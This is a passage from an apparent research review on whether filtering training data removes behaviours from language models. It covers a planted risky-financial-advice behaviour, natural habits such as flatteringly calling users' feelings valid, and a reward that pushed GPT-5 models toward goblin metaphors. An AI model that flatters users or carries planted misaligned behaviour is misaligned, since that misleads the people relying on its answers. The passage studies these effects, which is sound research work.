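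Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had much less success. They first tested their methods on a planted behaviour, using 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on all 12,000 gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. This fell to 13.9% when a random half of the data was removed, to 2.7% when a probe chose which half to remove, and to zero when a language model chose.

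They then fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples of its normal training data and studied seven natural behaviours, including a liberal lean and a habit of telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of examples that a method ranked as most responsible for a behaviour generally worked no better than removing a random 10%, with refusal of harmful requests the main exception. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words like "feelings" or "concern", yet the model kept using the phrase.

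Such a failure could mean that the methods chose the wrong examples, or that no small set of examples was responsible. Rosser and Lee favour the second explanation, because training on coding problems alone produced most of the same behaviours. They think that OLMo had already learned to play an assistant with these habits, and that almost any fine-tuning made it do so. Training on coding problems alone didn't increase refusal, but refusal returned when they added the examples blamed for it.

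Their planted behaviour was also an easy case, since half of the data taught it. A behaviour taught by 0.2% of the examples would be a fairer comparison. Their fine-tuning was so short that only 49% of the model's answers were usable as an assistant's replies, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3. Some of the measured behaviour may therefore just reflect how well the model had learned to hold a conversation.

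The two studies agree more than their results suggest, because the behaviour Goodfire studied also concerned refusal. *Concept Influence* likewise reports fewer harmful answers after filtering an ordinary fine-tuning dataset. There is much less evidence that filtering can remove a natural habit of style or opinion.

Companies often have to rely on less direct evidence for production models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its GPT-5 models came to mention goblins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward used to train this personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problems. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and showed the same tendency. The evidence that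 the reward caused the mentions is strong, though OpenAI doesn't report retraining the same model without it.

When retraining removes a natural behaviour, the original and retrained models can be used to test interpretability methods. Goodfire's OLMo models trained with and without the 30,000 pairs differ in a fault that nobody planted, and a model retrained without 30,000 random pairs can serve as the control. Investigators who didn't know about the fault could examine all three models, with no invented documents to reveal it.
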